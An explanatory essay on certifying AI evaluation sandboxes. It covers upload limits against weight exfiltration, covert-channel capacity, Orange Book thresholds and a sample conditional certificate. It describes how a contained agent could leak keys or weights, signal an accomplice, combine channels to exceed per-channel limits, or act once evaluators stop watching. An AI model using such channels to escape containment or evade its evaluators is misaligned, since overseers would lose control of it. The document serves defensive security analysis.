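Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that current models can have trillions of weights, which take up terabytes. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that, because the weights are so large, an operator might be able to prevent their theft by capping the total data that leaves its servers. The cap would be high enough to serve users but too low for an attacker to get the weights out, even after taking over the servers completely. According to Rinberg, a researcher who has worked on the idea, Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this purpose.

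Evaluations would fit easily under a one-terabyte cap. A run that uses 2.5 million tokens produces roughly 10 megabytes of text, so a terabyte would hold the text of about 100,000 such runs. But the cap has to cover all runs together, because a large developer may do far more than 100,000.

A certificate for smaller secrets needs to limit the total leakage as well as the rate. At 0.01 bits per second, a 20-hour run could leak 720 bits, which is more than a 512-bit key. Leaking part of a key can be enough, because someone who learns 40 bits of a 64-bit key has only about 17 million possibilities left, which an ordinary computer can easily try. Keeping keys out of the sandbox, as Anthropic requires for its API keys, is much simpler than proving that a channel is too slow to leak them.

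### Messages too short for a rate limit

Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be misleading for short messages. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel that takes 1 unit of time to carry the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1)

This approaches zero as n grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet the channel can carry any 4-bit message without error in 15 units of time. A channel that delivered 100 bits at once and then only noise would also have zero capacity.

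Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The owner specifies how much leakage to tolerate by a message's length, the time it takes and how accurately it arrives. For example, a certificate might state that nobody outside could receive a 20-bit message with 90% accuracy during a 20-hour run.

*A Survey and Taxonomy*, a review of research on covert channels, distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that are compromised only if information keeps flowing fast enough. A small leak could expose an encryption key, while exposing model weights would take a fast, sustained one, so a single rate is a poor way to describe the safety of a system that holds both.

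Neither kind of limit deals well with an agent that acts outside its sandbox. If the agent and an accomplice have agreed on a signal, one bit may be enough, and it would take 10 seconds to send at 0.1 bits per second. The note in which one of OpenAI's agents asked others for a missing file has 30 characters apart from the filename. At 8 bits per character, those characters would take 4 minutes to send at 1 bit per second. A command to delete a file can be shorter, and the damage depends on the file.

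Even a short inbound message could also matter, because a few words could tell an agent where to find a real target or that its evaluators have stopped watching. A capacity limit is therefore useful mainly for protecting secrets. To prevent outside actions, the evaluator has to make sure no outside machine will carry out the agent's commands at any speed.

### The thresholds governments chose

The US government set numerical thresholds for covert channels in section 8 of the Orange Book, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The guideline classifies a rate above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally produced it. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings under the guideline. Where possible, the system should be able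 to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

Slow channels were tolerated mainly because some were so deeply embedded in a system's design that removing them would have been very expensive, and because slowing a channel often slows legitimate work as well.

Moskowitz and Kang give an example of this trade-off. In a shared database, every user has to approve an update, so one user can send a bit to another by approving or refusing. The system can obscure the signal by making the other users refuse at random, but this also blocks legitimate updates. Their formulas give these results for a database with 13 users besides the sender and receiver:

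| Chance that each user refuses at random | Capacity per attempted update | Average attempts before a legitimate update succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 5 |
| 30% | 0.005 bits | 211 |

Even at 30%, when the database is almost useless, the capacity isn't zero. Other methods interfere less with normal use. The National Computer Security Center reports that making a computer's clock slightly unreliable to disrupt timing channels slowed one system by only 5% to 6%.

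According to the Center's own 1993 guide, no specific policy justified the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bits per second, and choosing suitable limits requires analysing the threat where the system will be used.

In one example, a computer processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits. A channel carrying 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image, so it would leak less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour. The Center considers this threat negligible. In the other example, a computer generates 64-bit keys that remain in use for 8 hours. A channel carrying 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the Center suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate in the first example.

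The satellite example is less reassuring than the Center suggests, because the Center treats every image as equally valuable. Someone who wanted one particular image could get it through the channel in less than four minutes. The example of the key is more convincing, and it shows that a rate the Orange Book would have ignored can be far too high.

Millen argues that the thresholds are too strict in some cases and too lax in others. The figure of 100 bits per second was based on the speed of teletype terminals, which had become rare by the time he wrote. It no longer seemed high, because some nearly unavoidable hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second. But he thinks even 1 bit per second is too much when the secret is a 512-bit key. He adds that the figures were guidelines, not requirements.

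Millen also recalls that people asked for years whether anyone had used a covert channel maliciously outside a demonstration, until the security expert Bob Morris said at a workshop that someone had.

### What a conditional certificate would contain

A conditional certificate would state a limit and the circumstances in which it holds. For an imaginary sandbox with 20-hour runs, it might look like this:

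| Part of the certificate | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Two servers that run the agent's tools, and the metal enclosure around them. The model's servers are outside. |
| Configuration | The exact hardware, software versions and settings. Any change suspends the certificate. |
| Assumptions | The processor works as its maker describes, nobody else has equipment within 20 metres, and the sandbox holds no working passwords. |
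| Channels considered | The model connection, the results file, power, heat, radio, sound and timing, with the search method and date for each. |
| Residual capacity | The model connection and results file may carry 20 megabytes per run. All other listed channels together may carry at most 0.001 bits per second, and no more than 72 bits per run. |
| Expiry | After six months, after 1,000 runs, or before the first test of a more capable model, whichever comes first. |

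The permitted channels in this example can carry about two million times as much as all the others. The 72-bit limit therefore does little to prevent leaks unless the evaluator also controls what happens to the model's messages and the results file. The limit on the number of runs also matters, because 1,000 runs at 72 bits each could leak 9 kilobytes, or four to five pages of text.

The certifier should estimate residual capacity under conditions that favour the sender. The National Computer Security Center recommends assuming that there is no noise, that no other program causes delays, and that the sender and receiver need no time to synchronise. In one of its examples, each bit takes about 21 milliseconds to send and read, which gives 47 bits per second. The Center also wants the certifier to document the test equipment and make sure others can repeat the measurements.

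Unlike a passed escape test, a capacity limit covers every way of encoding data, including those nobody has invented yet. If the certifier has described the channel correctly, even a more capable agent can't exceed the channel's capacity. The agent might still find a way to strengthen the signal, in which case the description was wrong.

An agent that used twenty channels at once, each carrying 0.1 bits per second, could leak 2 bits per second. The combined capacity can even exceed the sum of the separate capacities. For example, two lights could each go on and off at random, but always match when a secret bit is 1 and always differ when it is 0. An observer would have to see both lights to learn the bit. The certifier therefore has to consider what an observer could learn from all the channels combined. Even then, the stated capacity applies only to the channels considered.

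Much of this resembles a Common Criteria certificate, which covers a named version of a product in the configuration the evaluators examined. An accompanying document, the security target, describes the product's boundary, the threats it should resist, and assumptions about its surroundings, such as that its administrators are trustworthy. Certificates also expire, often after five years.

A Common Criteria certificate differs in two ways. It doesn't normally give a leakage rate, and its evaluators test the product against an attacker of a stated strength. For an AI sandbox, that stated strength would be out of date long before five years had passed, given how quickly new models have learned to escape from containers. An expiry date tied to the model under test would be safer than one tied only to the calendar.

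### Whether anyone certifies sandboxes now

As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to certify AI evaluation sandboxes as closed, or as leaking less than a stated amount. Certificates under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard assess an organisation's processes for managing AI, but don't measure what can leave a particular sandbox.

Governments have so far published advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* is guidance mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests and manage the risks. It recommends measures such as threat modelling and short-lived credentials, but doesn't set up a certification scheme. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute wanted to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, not to impose requirements on developers.

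Outside assessment of AI is also less independent than certification would require. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or commission from vendors they choose. It proposes a new body to provide accreditation and funding. That body might eventually accredit sandbox inspectors, though its main purpose would be to make evaluations of the AI systems themselves more independent.

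For now, the people responsible for a test decide whether its sandbox is good enough. AISI designed its sandboxing toolkit to help senior officials and technical leads choose safeguards case by case, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research have adopted parts of it. AISI's own teams, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, did the security work that let it resume testing after its incident.

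The 1993 guide calls a decision of this kind *accreditation*, an official's formal approval to operate a system with particular safeguards. *Certification* is the technical evaluation of how well the system meets its security requirements. The guide leaves leakage limits to the accreditors, because they know what information the system will hold and who might want it. AI evaluators already make decisions much like accreditation, but they have no independent certificate showing how much their sandboxes could leak.
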